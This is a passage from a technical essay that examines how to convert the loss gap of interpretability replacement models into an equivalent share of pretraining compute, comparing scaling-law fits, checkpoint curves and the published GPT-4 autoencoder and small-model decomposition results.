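| 90 | 0.016% | 1.9% | 0.29% |
| 98 | 5.3% | 27% | 9.1% |
| 98.5 | 10% | 35% | 14% |
| 99 | 20% | 48% | 24% |
| 99.9 | 83% | 92% | 84% |

The row for 98.5 percent shows how much the choice of unit affects the impression a result makes. The replacement model has a loss of 2.13 nats. A researcher could truthfully report that it recovers 98.5 percent of the loss, or that it matches a model about a third of the original's size, one about a seventh of the size, or one trained with a tenth of the compute. The one-third size and one-tenth compute figures are consistent because compute is proportional to size times data, and both shrink. If α and β were equal, a tenth of the compute would mean the square root of a tenth, or 32 percent, of both the parameters and the data.

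For small gaps, the fixed-data share of parameters nearly equals the share of compute, as in the row for 99.9 percent. With the data fixed, training compute is proportional to model size, so a model with 84 percent of the parameters takes 84 percent of the compute to train. Cutting the data too would reach the same loss with slightly less compute. But a small departure from the best split between parameters and data wastes almost no compute, so the two figures separate only as the gap grows.

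Chudnovsky and colleagues argue against measures like the fixed-data one. Earlier work had reported the damage from repeated data as a reduction in "effective parameter count", and had trained every model on the same number of tokens. They object that this undertrains the large models and overtrains the small ones, which makes the result hard to compare across model sizes and training lengths. The objection is fair for comparisons between models. For a single original model, though, the fixed-data size is well defined, and a researcher with a family of models trained on identical data can look it up without assuming anything about the best split between model size and data.

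Calculating the fixed-data size from a fitted law requires an extra assumption. The data penalty cancels only because the Chinchilla law adds it to the size penalty. *Skaling* (2026) proposes raising the sum of the two penalties to a further power, so that the effect of a shortage of parameters depends on how much data the model saw. The data penalty then stays in the equation, and two original models with the same size penalty and the same loss gap can have different equivalent sizes. The data-scaled definition has a different weakness, since it relies on knowing the best split between parameters and data. According to *Skaling*, the ratio of tokens to parameters predicted by the Chinchilla law moves away from the ratio predicted by the law in *Skaling* as compute grows, and the two differ a hundredfold at the largest compute budgets.

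### How much the fitted curve matters

The irreducible loss has to be estimated, since no model has had unlimited parameters and data. The conversion is sensitive to this estimate because its denominator, *R*, is the small difference between the original model's loss and the estimate.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) shows how far the estimate can move on nearly the same data. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure in the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the same law again. Their values, *E* = 1.817, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, fit the points much better than the published ones. Hoffmann and colleagues have confirmed that part of the discrepancy arose because their fitting program averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them, which made it stop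 too early. Rounding the published constants made the fit even worse.

With the refit, the original model's reducible loss is 0.183 nats instead of 0.31, and the exponent γ is 0.178. The row for 98 percent becomes

$$\left(1 + \frac{0.176}{0.183}\right)^{-1/0.178} \approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 percent of the compute, less than half of the earlier figure. The higher floor and the steeper exponent pull in opposite directions here. Changing only the floor would have given 1.2 percent, and changing only the exponent 8.0 percent. Anyone who takes *E* from one fit and the exponent from another can therefore get a worse answer than either fit provides.

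The comparison also includes three other sets of constants. The first is the unrounded version of Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, which Besiroglu and colleagues found in comments in the source file of Hoffmann's paper. The second comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which fitted the law to 54 runs on the web corpus C4. The third comes from an earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues and is a power law with no floor, in which loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.057.

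| Reference curve | Irreducible loss | Exponent γ | Compute share for 98 percent recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.154 | 5.3% |
| The same, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.155 | 5.3% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.178 | 2.3% |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.869 | 0.176 | 0.8% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.057 | 23% |

Rounding distorts the predicted losses but hardly affects the conversion, which uses only a ratio in which most of the distortion cancels. A loss of 2.00 nats on different text describes a different model, so the C4 figure is not a second estimate for the same one. The loss gap, the original model's loss and the irreducible loss must all refer to the same text and the same tokens.

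The 23 percent is the least credible entry. Pearce and Song attribute the small exponent to the Kaplan study leaving out some of each model's parameters and the compute spent on them, using small models, and fitting a formula with no floor. They recommend including a floor. Without one, the original's entire 2.00 nats count as reducible, which makes a gap of 0.18 look small, so a researcher could choose this curve to get a flattering number.

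Some of the uncertainty remains even within a single data set. Besiroglu and colleagues give their irreducible loss a standard error of 0.03 nats. Shifting the irreducible loss by that much in either direction, with the exponent held fixed, gives answers from 1.4 to 3.4 percent. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of training runs, including the one Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, and looked for other constants that fit the runs at least as well as those found by the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest training compute in each set, these fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute they implied for one target loss. Part of that spread arises because the standard procedure fails to find the best fit, but they show on artificial data that the spread can remain large even among fits within 1 percent of the best.

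A factor of 146 would make the scale useless, but few conversions need such a long extrapolation. The replacement model is weaker than the original, so its loss is often within the range of ordinary models that someone has already trained. The developer also knows how much compute the original used, and can divide by that figure instead of reading it from the curve, as Chudnovsky and colleagues do. The curve then has to be accurate only at the replacement's loss, but the original scores exactly 100 percent only if it lies on the curve.

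### Measurement error and the steep end of the curve

Suppose the curve is right and the only error is 0.01 nats in the measured loss gap, which is close to the noise between repeated training runs. This error shifts every percentage score in the worked case by 0.11 points, but its effect on the compute scale depends on the replacement model's position on the curve.

| Percent recovered | Share of compute | With the gap 0.01 nats larger | With the gap 0.01 nats smaller |
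|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 5.3% | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| 99 | 20% | 17% | 23% |
| 99.9 | 83% | 68% | 103% |

At 98 percent the error is tolerable and much smaller than the disagreement between the two fits. At 99.9 percent the measurement is too imprecise to distinguish a replacement that has lost a third of the compute from one that has lost none. Errors in the curve can be larger. When Bryant and Liu fitted the Chinchilla law to the nine-tenths of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs that used the least compute and predicted the rest, the typical error was 2.3 percent of the loss, or about 0.05 nats at a loss of 2. If the curve were correct at the original's loss but off by 0.05 nats at the replacement's, the value in the 98 percent row could be anywhere from 2.8 to 11 percent. Errors that shift the curve by the same amount at both points partly cancel.

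The reason for the growing sensitivity is visible in the derivative of the conversion formula. For a small increase in the gap, the proportional fall in equivalent compute is

$$-\frac{d \ln (C_2/C_1)}{d\,d} = \frac{1}{\gamma\,(R + d)}$$

The right-hand side is largest when *d* is zero, that is, when the replacement is almost as good as the original. It also grows as *R* shrinks, and *R* is smallest for the strongest models. Both effects occur because each further nat of loss reduction takes more compute than the last. In the worked case, going from half of the compute to all of it lowered the loss by only 0.035 nats, so a replacement model that misses those 0.035 nats has lost the equivalent of half the training compute.

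Chudnovsky and colleagues describe the same sensitivity for their curve, where a 1 percent change in the reducible loss changes the compute ratio by about 3 percent. With the smaller Chinchilla exponent, the change is about 6.5 percent. They add that the ratios for their smaller models are less certain because those models are closer to the floor. This must be backwards. Their fitted law puts a 34-million-parameter model trained without repetition about 2.4 nats above the floor and a 344-million-parameter one about 0.56 nats above it, so the larger model's ratio depends more on where the floor is.

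The same percentage can therefore mean very different things for stronger and weaker models. The next table varies only the original model's loss, holding the Chinchilla constants and the uniform-guess baseline fixed.

| Original's loss | Reducible loss | Compute share for a gap of 0.1 nats | Compute share for 98 percent recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.69 | 1.00 | 54% | 37% |
| 2.00 | 0.31 | 16% | 5.3% |
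| 1.79 | 0.10 | 1.1% | 0.12% |

The last row extrapolates the scaling law well beyond the runs used to fit it, and it would be impossible under the refit, because 1.79 is below that fit's irreducible loss. The first two rows already affect how explanations compare. If two teams each recover 98 percent, one on a small model and the other on a large one, the second team's replacement corresponds to a much smaller fraction of its original model's training compute. As researchers apply an interpretability method to stronger models, its percentage could therefore hold steady or even improve slightly while its score on the compute scale falls.

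## Which comparison model sets the scale

The conversion formula compares the replacement with a series of ideal models that split their compute optimally between parameters and data. Few real models split it this way. A researcher can take the reference curve from four sources, and the same loss gap can give a different fraction on each curve.

### Four reference curves

A fitted scaling law describes models trained separately from scratch at many sizes and training lengths. Using a published law requires no new training runs, while fitting a new one takes dozens or hundreds, most of them small. The researcher assumes that the law holds for the original model's text, tokenizer and training method, and that its loss floor is right. A floor that is too low makes the fraction too high, and vice versa.

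Using the original model's own checkpoints takes less compute. The researcher measures the loss of each checkpoint and finds the point in training at which it equalled the replacement's loss, as Bushnaq and colleagues did. The text, tokenizer and architecture match automatically, and the researcher only has to run the checkpoints, provided that the developer kept them. The resulting fraction of compute is usually inaccurate, because the method assumes that a checkpoint saved a tenth of the way through training shows the loss achievable with a tenth of the compute. The learning rate makes the fraction too high, and very long training can make it too low.

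Smaller models of the same family allow a comparison by size, with no new training if the family already exists. The comparison is fair only if the developer tuned the small models as carefully as the large one. If not, it takes a bigger model to match the replacement, and the explanation looks better than it is. A family also has few members, so one usually has to interpolate between two of them, and even the weakest may be better than the replacement. To place the worst replacements of a 67-million-parameter model, one would need models much smaller than that.

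In *Dmitry's Koan*, Vaintrob proposes a fourth option, damaging the original model until its loss reaches a chosen value. He calls the result a "natural degradation". This takes more work than running checkpoints and doesn't directly give a fraction of compute.

### Checkpoints and the learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually raise it to a peak early in training and then lower it slowly, most often along a cosine curve that ends at about a tenth of the peak. Each step is based on a small random batch of text, so its direction is only roughly right. With a high learning rate, the weights keep overshooting and bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss. When the rate falls, they settle toward the bottom and the loss drops.

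*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) tests this on small language models. At any given number of steps, the best model was the one whose cosine schedule ended there. A longer run had used the same compute by that step but had a higher loss because its learning rate was still high. The paper also describes a 210-million-parameter model whose learning rate stayed constant for most of training and fell to zero over the last fifth of the steps. The loss dropped sharply during this "cooldown" and ended almost exactly level with that of the best cosine run. Moving the weights in a straight line from their pre-cooldown to their post-cooldown values also lowered the loss smoothly, as one would expect if they were settling within a single valley. The theoretical bound on the loss in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate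 Scheduling* (2025) shows a parallel effect. It contains logarithmic terms under a constant learning rate, and these terms disappear with a cooldown.

A mid-training checkpoint is therefore weaker than a model that finished training with the same compute. As a result, the replacement's loss matches a checkpoint too late in training, which makes the compute fraction too high.

One remedy is to run a cooldown from each checkpoint of interest. In the 2024 experiments, a cooldown over 10 to 20 percent of the steps matched a cosine run, and in one long run 5 percent nearly did. The extra steps have to be counted in the compute. Averaging the weights over a stretch of training takes less compute because it requires no further training, but it does require closely spaced checkpoints. On a run with a constant learning rate, averaging removed much of the excess loss, but not all. On a cosine run,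 the averaged checkpoints had largely the same losses as completed shorter runs.

### Training past the compute-optimal point

Developers often train a model on far more text than is compute-optimal for its size, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. The loss falls very slowly late in such a run, so a small loss gap corresponds to a large share of the training on the model's own training curve.

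OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI's family of open models with published checkpoints, is a useful example. In *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted the Chinchilla law to their own models of 145 million to 2.8 billion parameters and to the two OLMo 2 models with 6.5 and 12.7 billion. They required the two exponents to be equal and obtained *E* = 1.928, *A* = 237.7, *B* = 596.2 and α = β = 0.302.

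The smaller OLMo 2 model was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, or some 600 per parameter. Under this law, the best ratio is 21 tokens per parameter at every compute budget. The law predicts a loss of 2.28 nats for the OLMo 2 model, of which 0.257 comes from its limited size and 0.093 from its limited data. A compute-optimal model with the same loss would have 23 billion parameters and 490 billion training tokens, and its limited size and limited data would contribute equally to the loss.

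Suppose an explanation of each of these models has a loss gap of 0.1 nats. The table gives the equivalent share of compute on different curves, all calculated from Chen and colleagues' constants.

| Comparison models | Original is OLMo 2, 6.5B | Original is compute-optimal, 23B |
|---|---|---|
| Same size, fewer tokens | 8.9% | 22% |
| Fewer parameters, same tokens | 34% | 22% |
| Compute-optimal, as a share of what an optimal model with the original's loss would need | 19% | 19% |
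| Compute-optimal, as a share of what the original actually used | 8.3% | 19% |

The choice of curve hardly matters for the compute-optimal original, but it changes the answer by a factor of four for OLMo 2. Adding 0.1 nats to OLMo 2's data penalty of 0.093 more than doubles it, which is equivalent to removing 91 percent of the tokens. Adding the same amount to its size penalty raises that penalty by only 39 percent, equivalent to removing about two thirds of the parameters.

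The first row is what OLMo 2's checkpoints would show if the learning rate had come down before each of them. If the relevant checkpoints instead had losses 0.05 nats (an invented figure) higher than finished runs of the same length, the reading would be 24 percent instead of 8.9 percent. The two biases would partly cancel, and nobody could tell from the final number that either was present.

In the last row, even a perfect replacement for OLMo 2 would score only 44 percent, because an optimal model would reach OLMo 2's loss with 44 percent of the compute that OLMo 2 used. The third row avoids this by using the compute that the curve gives for the original's loss instead of the original's actual compute. It also gives both originals the same score, so it is better for comparing explanations of models with different training histories. For a single model, the first row is more concrete because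 it shows how far along that model's training the replacement would be.

These figures depend on the accuracy of the fit, whose mean squared error of 0.0014 corresponds to a typical error of nearly 0.04 nats. That is large compared with a gap of 0.1 nats, although errors common to the original and the comparison model cancel. The contrast between the two columns is more reliable than the individual percentages because it depends mainly on OLMo 2's data penalty being much smaller than its size penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly note that comparing their result with an earlier one for GPT-4 assumes that the two original models were about equally close to compute-optimal.

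### Natural degradation

Vaintrob sees another drawback to checkpoints. He argues in *Dmitry’s Koan* that models often learn narrow habits first and general rules later. An early checkpoint would then have the habits without the rules, the opposite of what he wants in a comparison model. He thinks a good explanation should be free to ignore trivia, such as a memorised quotation from obscure fan fiction that a few dozen web pages repeat, so the weakened model used for comparison should have lost the trivia too.

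Vaintrob proposes choosing at random among all the sets of weights that lie near the trained ones and have the desired loss. Langevin sampling, an existing method, can do this approximately. It alternates ordinary training steps, which lower the loss, with random changes to the weights, which raise it. The size of the random changes determines the loss at which the two balance. Circuits that take a lot of information to specify but lower the loss only a little should disappear first, because far more settings of the weights lack them than have them. Vaintrob describes the result as the best compression of the original model that still reaches the chosen loss.

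He puts the compute required "somewhere between finetuning and retraining", depending on how unbiased the sample has to be. He considers this a small amount, which is true for a small model, but the upper end of that range would be prohibitive for a large commercial one.

Langevin sampling produces a weaker model, but it doesn't show how much compute would be needed to train one like it. It does provide the local learning coefficient, an estimate of how many parameters the compressed model effectively needs. A researcher could report the ratio of the coefficients at the two losses as a kind of equivalent size, but this differs from the size of a separately trained model. The method also assumes that the sampler explores the surrounding weights properly. If it doesn't, the random changes may destroy general circuits along with the trivia. Vaintrob's post contains no measurements, so it is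 unclear whether the result would be too high or too low.

He wants degraded models mainly for another purpose, which is to test interpretability hypotheses. An experiment may fail on the full model because of many small effects that its hypothesis doesn't cover. Repeating it on a series of weaker models whose weights still resemble the original's could show the level of loss at which the hypothesis becomes accurate. A smaller model or a scaling law can't be used this way because neither shares the original's circuits.

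### Natural scale

Vaintrob's post also proposes measuring the gap against a model's "natural scale", the difference between the model's loss and that of the best model available. If GPT-NeoX were the best available, the natural scale of the Cerebras model with 2.7 billion parameters would be 1.83 − 1.52 = 0.31 nats, and a gap of 0.1 nats would be about a third of that.

The natural scale is close to the reducible loss in the conversion formula, but it uses the best model's loss instead of the fitted floor, so it needs no extrapolation to unlimited parameters and data. Because the best model's loss is still above the true floor, the natural scale is always smaller than the true reducible loss, and using it in the formula would make the fraction too low. The natural scale also changes whenever somebody releases a better model, and it is zero for the best model itself.

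Vaintrob lists several doubts about this comparison. One is that fine-tuning (further training to make a model follow instructions or behave in a certain way) raises the loss on ordinary text by unpredictable amounts. The comparison therefore has to use models that haven't been fine-tuned, or a measure that works equally well for all of them. Another doubt is that some models could easily lower their loss by scaling up their largest logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. A difference in loss from this scaling is weak evidence about what the models compute.

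That problem can also affect replacement models. If an autoencoder leaves the model overconfident or underconfident, rescaling the logits would remove part of the gap and raise the compute fraction without improving the explanation. Vaintrob concedes more generally that loss may not be a good measure of precision and that natural degradation may not be a good way to vary it. He expects that better scales exist in many settings, and mentions Bushnaq's work on measures based on circuit size.

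### Lessons from algorithmic progress

Researchers who study how quickly training methods improve have for several years measured a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Pretraining compute recovered is the same kind of ratio, applied to a replacement model instead of a new training method.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained variants of a small GPT-2 at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. When a variant did worse than the baseline, they found the step on the baseline's loss curve that matched the variant's best loss. This is the checkpoint method under another name. In the smaller model, sparse attention, which lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones, raised the loss by 0.087 nats. Its gain was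 0.515, meaning that the baseline reached the same loss with roughly half its compute.

Layer normalization, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention together gave a gain of 3.48 in the smaller model and 1.80 in the larger one, but they lowered the loss by only 0.143 nats in the smaller model, compared with 0.255 in the larger. One likely reason is that both models trained for the same number of steps, so the larger one was on an earlier, steeper part of its curve, where lowering the loss by a given amount takes less compute. The larger model's results should be treated with caution, however, because the table lists a gain of 0.964 for sparse attention in that model. Its loss was 0.124 nats below the baseline's final loss, which implies a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition.

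*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It compares transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times less to reach 4.4 nats. Loss falls faster with compute for transformers than for LSTMs, so no single number describes the advantage, and the paper defines it as a function of compute.

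The choice of reference model can even determine whether any progress appears. One example is a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. The series appears to improve by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but by zero when compared with ordinary transformers, because its gain over them stays at a constant factor of two. These growth rates are extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, but the reference would matter even if the exact numbers changed, because the scaling slopes differ.

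The recipe behind the comparison models therefore matters for an explanation. Suppose they come from an older method that needs three times as much compute at every scale. If the researcher takes both amounts of compute from the curve, the factor of three cancels. If the researcher divides by the compute the original actually used, the fraction is three times too high and can exceed 100 percent. When the older method's disadvantage grows with scale, as the LSTM's does, it doesn't cancel in either case.

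The slope varies even among transformers. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093, close to what others had found with the same tokenizer but well below the 0.154 of Hoffmann and colleagues, who used a different tokenizer and different data. A gap of 42 percent of the reducible loss is equivalent to training with 10 percent of the compute under the larger exponent, but only 2.3 percent under the smaller one.

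Their experiments also suggest that compute fractions measured separately for different parts of a model should not be multiplied together. Multiplying the separate gains of the improvements they tested predicts a combined gain of 21.7 over the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9. For an explanation that covers two layers, the only safe way to get the combined figure is to replace both layers at once and measure the loss.

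### Effective parameter counts

Equivalent model size has also been used before. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) studies models that send each token through only part of the network, and defines a model's "effective parameter count" as the size of an ordinary dense model with the same loss. Every model was trained on 130 billion tokens, and the paper warns that these counts hold only for that amount of training data.

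The idea then spread to quantization, which stores a model's weights or activations with fewer bits. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) treats training at low precision as a reduction in the effective parameter count. *Compression Scaling Laws* (2025) extends this to sparsity, where many weights are zero, by multiplying the parameter count in the Chinchilla law by a number that depends on the type of compression. *QuEST* (2025) fits such a multiplier for each level of precision, and *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) makes it a smooth function that levels off near 1 as the number of bits increases.

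One could say that a 4-bit model is worth 70 percent of its parameters, and describe an explanation the same way. Such a constant multiplier implies that the loss gap doesn't depend on how much data the model saw. In 268 training runs with 4-bit precision, Chen and colleagues found that it does. The gap grew by 22 percent on average when the training data increased from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. With 4-bit weights, the older constant-multiplier formula missed the measured gaps by 19.3 percent on average, even though it was fitted separately for each quantization setting. A formula that includes the amount of data missed them by 5.2 percent.

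The effect on the equivalent size is modest over this range. For a model with 594 million parameters, 4-bit weights and activations, and a shared scale for every 128 numbers, their constants give a gap of 0.048 nats after 10 billion tokens, which corresponds to 75 percent of the parameters, and 0.057 nats after 100 billion, which corresponds to 71 percent.

Quantizing a model after training is a closer parallel to interpretability work such as splicing in an autoencoder, because both change a finished model that has no chance to adapt. Kumar and colleagues found that the damage from this quantization grows with the amount of training data, and that eventually more pretraining makes the quantized model worse. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports that in quantized Pythia checkpoints the damage shrinks as models get larger. If autoencoders follow the same pattern, a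 long-trained original would appear to lose more compute on its own training curve, because the loss gap would be larger and each nat of it would correspond to more compute.

### What a report has to state

To reproduce a compute fraction or an equivalent size, a reader needs the following:

- The losses of the original and the replacement in nats per token, with the test text, the tokenizer and the context length. With these, anyone can redo the conversion on another curve.
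- The reference curve itself. For a fitted law, this means the unrounded constants and the range of models behind them. For checkpoints or smaller models, it means the loss and training compute of each one near the replacement's loss, and the method of interpolation.
- The learning-rate schedule, if the curve consists of checkpoints, and whether the researcher used a cooldown or averaged the weights.
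- The original's parameter count and number of training tokens, which show how far past the compute-optimal point it is.
- The compute in the denominator, which may be what the original used or what the curve gives for its loss, and the score that a perfect replacement would get.
- For an equivalent size, the rule for the smaller model's training data and the way of counting parameters. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has about 67 million parameters in all, but only about 28 million without the tables that convert between tokens and activations.
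- The uncertainty in the gap and in the curve, carried through to the final fraction.

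## What has been measured on this scale

Only two research teams seem to have published a figure for pretraining compute recovered, and neither reported everything on that list. The first studied GPT-4 and published two percentages without the losses used to calculate them. The second studied a model with 67 million parameters and published enough detail for others to recalculate the results on different scales.

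### The autoencoder for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* in June 2024, six weeks after the Alignment Forum exchange. The first author, Leo Gao, is presumably the leogao who took part in that exchange. They trained an autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million items on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. It reconstructs the residual stream at one point, five sixths of the way through the network. They chose a late layer because it should contain many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token.

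When Gao and colleagues replaced the original activation in GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the loss rose to that of a language model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A footnote gives the conventional score for the same autoencoder, 98.2 percent of the loss recovered relative to zero ablation. They include that score only for completeness and repeat leogao's objection to it.

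OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, equates the altered GPT-4 with a model trained with "roughly 10x less compute". This wording is clearer than "10 percent of the pretraining compute", which is easy to misremember as "10 percent less compute". With the Chinchilla exponent, training with a tenth of the compute raises the loss by 42 percent of the reducible loss, while training with 10 percent less compute raises it by 1.6 percent, so the misreading makes the loss gap look about 26 times smaller than it was.

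The passage that reports the result doesn't give losses in nats or identify the reference curve used to get the 10 percent figure. The curve may have come from smaller models, since Gao and colleagues had a series of them with GPT-4's architecture and training setup. They ran all their experiments on texts of only 64 tokens. Models predict worse with so little context, so the comparison is fair only if the reference curve's losses were also measured on 64-token texts.

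The two percentages constrain the missing losses. If the reference curve has the Chinchilla exponent, the loss gap was 0.42 times GPT-4's reducible loss. By the definition of percent recovered, the gap was also 1.8 percent of the distance from GPT-4's loss to that of the zeroed model, so that distance was about 24 times GPT-4's reducible loss. If zeroing added 10 nats, as it did at a typical layer of Pythia-2.8B, the gap was 0.18 nats and the reducible loss was 0.42 nats. If it added 26 nats, as at Pythia's layer 28, the gap was 0.47 nats and the reducible loss was 1.1 nats. The first pair seems more plausible for such a strong model, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. It is unsurprising that 98.2 percent recovered corresponded to 10 percent of the compute, since for the invented 2.00-nat model used earlier to illustrate the conversion, it corresponds to about 7 percent.

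OpenAI suggested that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of dictionary items. According to the scaling law in its paper, a larger dictionary would reduce the autoencoder's reconstruction error only to a certain level. For GPT-4, with 32 items active at a time, the law predicts an error of 30 percent for 16 million items, 22 percent for a trillion, and 20 percent for an unlimited number, where 100 percent is the error from always guessing the average activation. A trillion items is far outside the range of the fit, so the exact figures mean little. But Gao and colleagues also found that, with the number of active items fixed, the loss gap follows a power law in the reconstruction error. If the error has a floor, the gap does too, and the compute recovered would stay below 100 percent unless the autoencoder used more items at once.

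### A decomposition of a whole small model

The second measurement comes from Bushnaq and colleagues. Their paper is dated April 2026, and the web version Goodfire posted on 5 May has the same results table. They decomposed every weight matrix in the model except the embeddings, which convert between tokens and activations, so their replacement model alters all four layers at once.

The researchers tested six ways of setting the masks. Most were based on an importance score from 0 to 1 that a second network gives each piece at each token. In all six, they left out the small remainder that the pieces don't capture. The losses and compute figures in the table below are theirs, and the last two columns convert those losses into percent recovered.

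| Masks | Loss, nats | Pretraining compute recovered | Percent recovered, baseline of uniform guessing | Percent recovered, baseline of zeroed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Every piece fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9 | 99.99 |
| Random, between the piece's importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.4 | 99.8 |
| On if importance is above 0, otherwise off | 2.94 | 11.8% | 97.2 | 99.7 |
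| On if importance is above 0.1, otherwise off | 2.95 | 11.3% | 97.0 | 99.6 |
| Equal to the importance | 2.99 | 9.4% | 96.5 | 99.6 |
| On if importance is above 0.5, otherwise off | 3.02 | 8.0% | 96.2 | 99.5 |

The 82.4 percent shows that the pieces add up to nearly the original weights, but it doesn't test the claim that the model needs few of them at a time. A small change in the measured loss would also shift the figure a lot, because the last 17.6 percent of training lowered the loss by only about 0.01 nats.

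On average, random masks leave a piece of zero importance half on, so the replacement still contains much of what is unnecessary at that token according to the explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained the decomposition to withstand such masks, so the 26.9 percent measures performance on something close to the training task.

The on-or-off masks come closest to the usual idea of running only the explained parts. They keep only the pieces with an importance above 0, about 2 percent of those in use. Running the model on these pieces recovers 11.8 percent of its pretraining compute.

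Bushnaq and colleagues report that including such masks in the training objective produces almost perfect reconstruction. They warn that this would not show that the decomposition had captured more of the model, so they left the masks out of training. The near-perfect reconstruction probably arises because the network that assigns the importances reads the original model's activations at every layer. By the last layers the original model has nearly computed its prediction, so the network could learn to pick whichever masks reproduce it. The 8 to 12 percent they measured is therefore more informative than a higher figure from a decomposition trained to score well on this test.

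### The same results as percent recovered

All six replacement models score high in both percent-recovered columns. Against a uniform-guessing baseline of 10.83 nats, the scores run from 96.2 to 99.9 percent. Against a zeroed-weights baseline, even the worst replacement scores 99.5 percent. The compute figures for the same six models differ by a factor of ten.

The zeroed-weights column is approximate because it uses a KL divergence as the rise in loss. Bushnaq and colleagues report in a footnote that the KL divergence between the original model and a copy with all its weight matrices zeroed is about 67.2 nats. KL divergence averages the difference in log probability over the original model's predicted distribution of tokens, while the loss gap averages it over the tokens that actually come next. The two can differ a lot. The KL divergence was 0.24 nats in a test that applied random masks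 to only some of the matrices at a time, while the loss gap was 0.13 nats with random masks on all of them. Still, if the true rise from zeroing were half or twice 67.2 nats, the lowest score would only move to 99.1 or 99.8 percent.

A divergence of 67 nats is far worse than uniform guessing, which could produce at most 10.8 nats. The zeroed copy must therefore have kept its embeddings, because without them it would guess uniformly. With only embeddings left, each position has information only about its own token. This model uses the same table to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the zeroed copy probably predicts with great confidence that each token will be followed by itself.

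### The training curve behind the figures

The compute figures come from the model's own training curve, which covers 100,000 steps, each on 1,024 texts of 512 tokens. The total is 52 billion tokens, or about 780 per parameter. The learning rate rose to its peak over the first 600 steps, then followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of the peak. It was still at 99 percent of the peak when the model's loss reached 3.02 nats, and at 85 percent when the loss reached 2.84.

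The high learning rate makes the lower compute figures too high, while the very long training tends to make them too low. Finding out which bias is larger would require training the same model for, say, 8,000 steps with a schedule that ends there, which would take little compute at this size. If the shorter run finished with a loss below 3.02 nats, the 8.0 percent figure would be an overestimate of the training this model needs to match the replacement.

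### Comparing the two results

Bushnaq and colleagues compare their 8 to 27 percent with the 10 percent that Gao and colleagues report for GPT-4. They consider their result favourable because they replaced a whole model, while Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer.

The upper end of their range shouldn't count here, because it comes from the random masks. An autoencoder uses only the dictionary items it selects and omits the rest entirely, which corresponds to the on-or-off masks. Those masks recover 8.0 to 11.8 percent, so the two results are roughly equal.

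An equal score is more impressive for a whole model than for one layer. In the GPT-4 experiment, all the other layers worked normally, while in the decomposition the errors of 24 altered matrices could add up from layer to layer. But GPT-4 is a much harder subject than a four-layer model. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error. It is unknown whether the decomposition would still recover 8 percent on a model close to GPT-4's size.

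The reference curves are also a problem, as Bushnaq and colleagues partly acknowledge in their caveat about compute-optimality. If the GPT-4 figure came from a series of models with a near-optimal balance of size and data, the small model's loss gaps should be converted to compute using a similar curve. For a rough estimate, GPT-NeoX has a loss of 1.52 nats on the Pile, which is also the source of the small model's training text, so the irreducible loss there can't be higher than that. The small model's reducible loss is then at least 1.19 nats, ignoring differences in the test texts and their length. With the Chinchilla exponent, the on-or-off masks would recover at least 22 to 32 percent of the compute of an optimal model with the original's loss. With the smaller exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, they would recover at least 8 to 15 percent.

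The decomposition might therefore explain about as much as the GPT-4 autoencoder or much more, depending on a curve that nobody has published.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran tests on a single original model, which avoids most of these problems. They trained transcoders to replace the four MLPs of their small model while matching its final output. The best had a loss gap of 0.18 nats. Interpolating between the rows of the table puts that at about 18 percent of the pretraining compute, compared with 11.8 percent for the decomposition's best on-or-off masks. The transcoders had an easier task because they left the original model's attention unchanged.

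In that test, each transcoder read the unaltered model's activations at its layer. When transcoders trained this way read activations that earlier transcoders had altered, the gap grew to between 2.9 and 3.5 nats, far beyond the table's range. The decomposition had similar gaps in both tests, from 0.32 to 0.42 nats, or at most about 8 percent of the compute. This is hard to reconcile with the main table, where on-or-off masks on all 24 matrices raised the loss by only 0.23 nats. But the transcoder result shows that the same explanation can score 18 percent or almost nothing, depending on how the researcher runs the replacement model.

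### Later work

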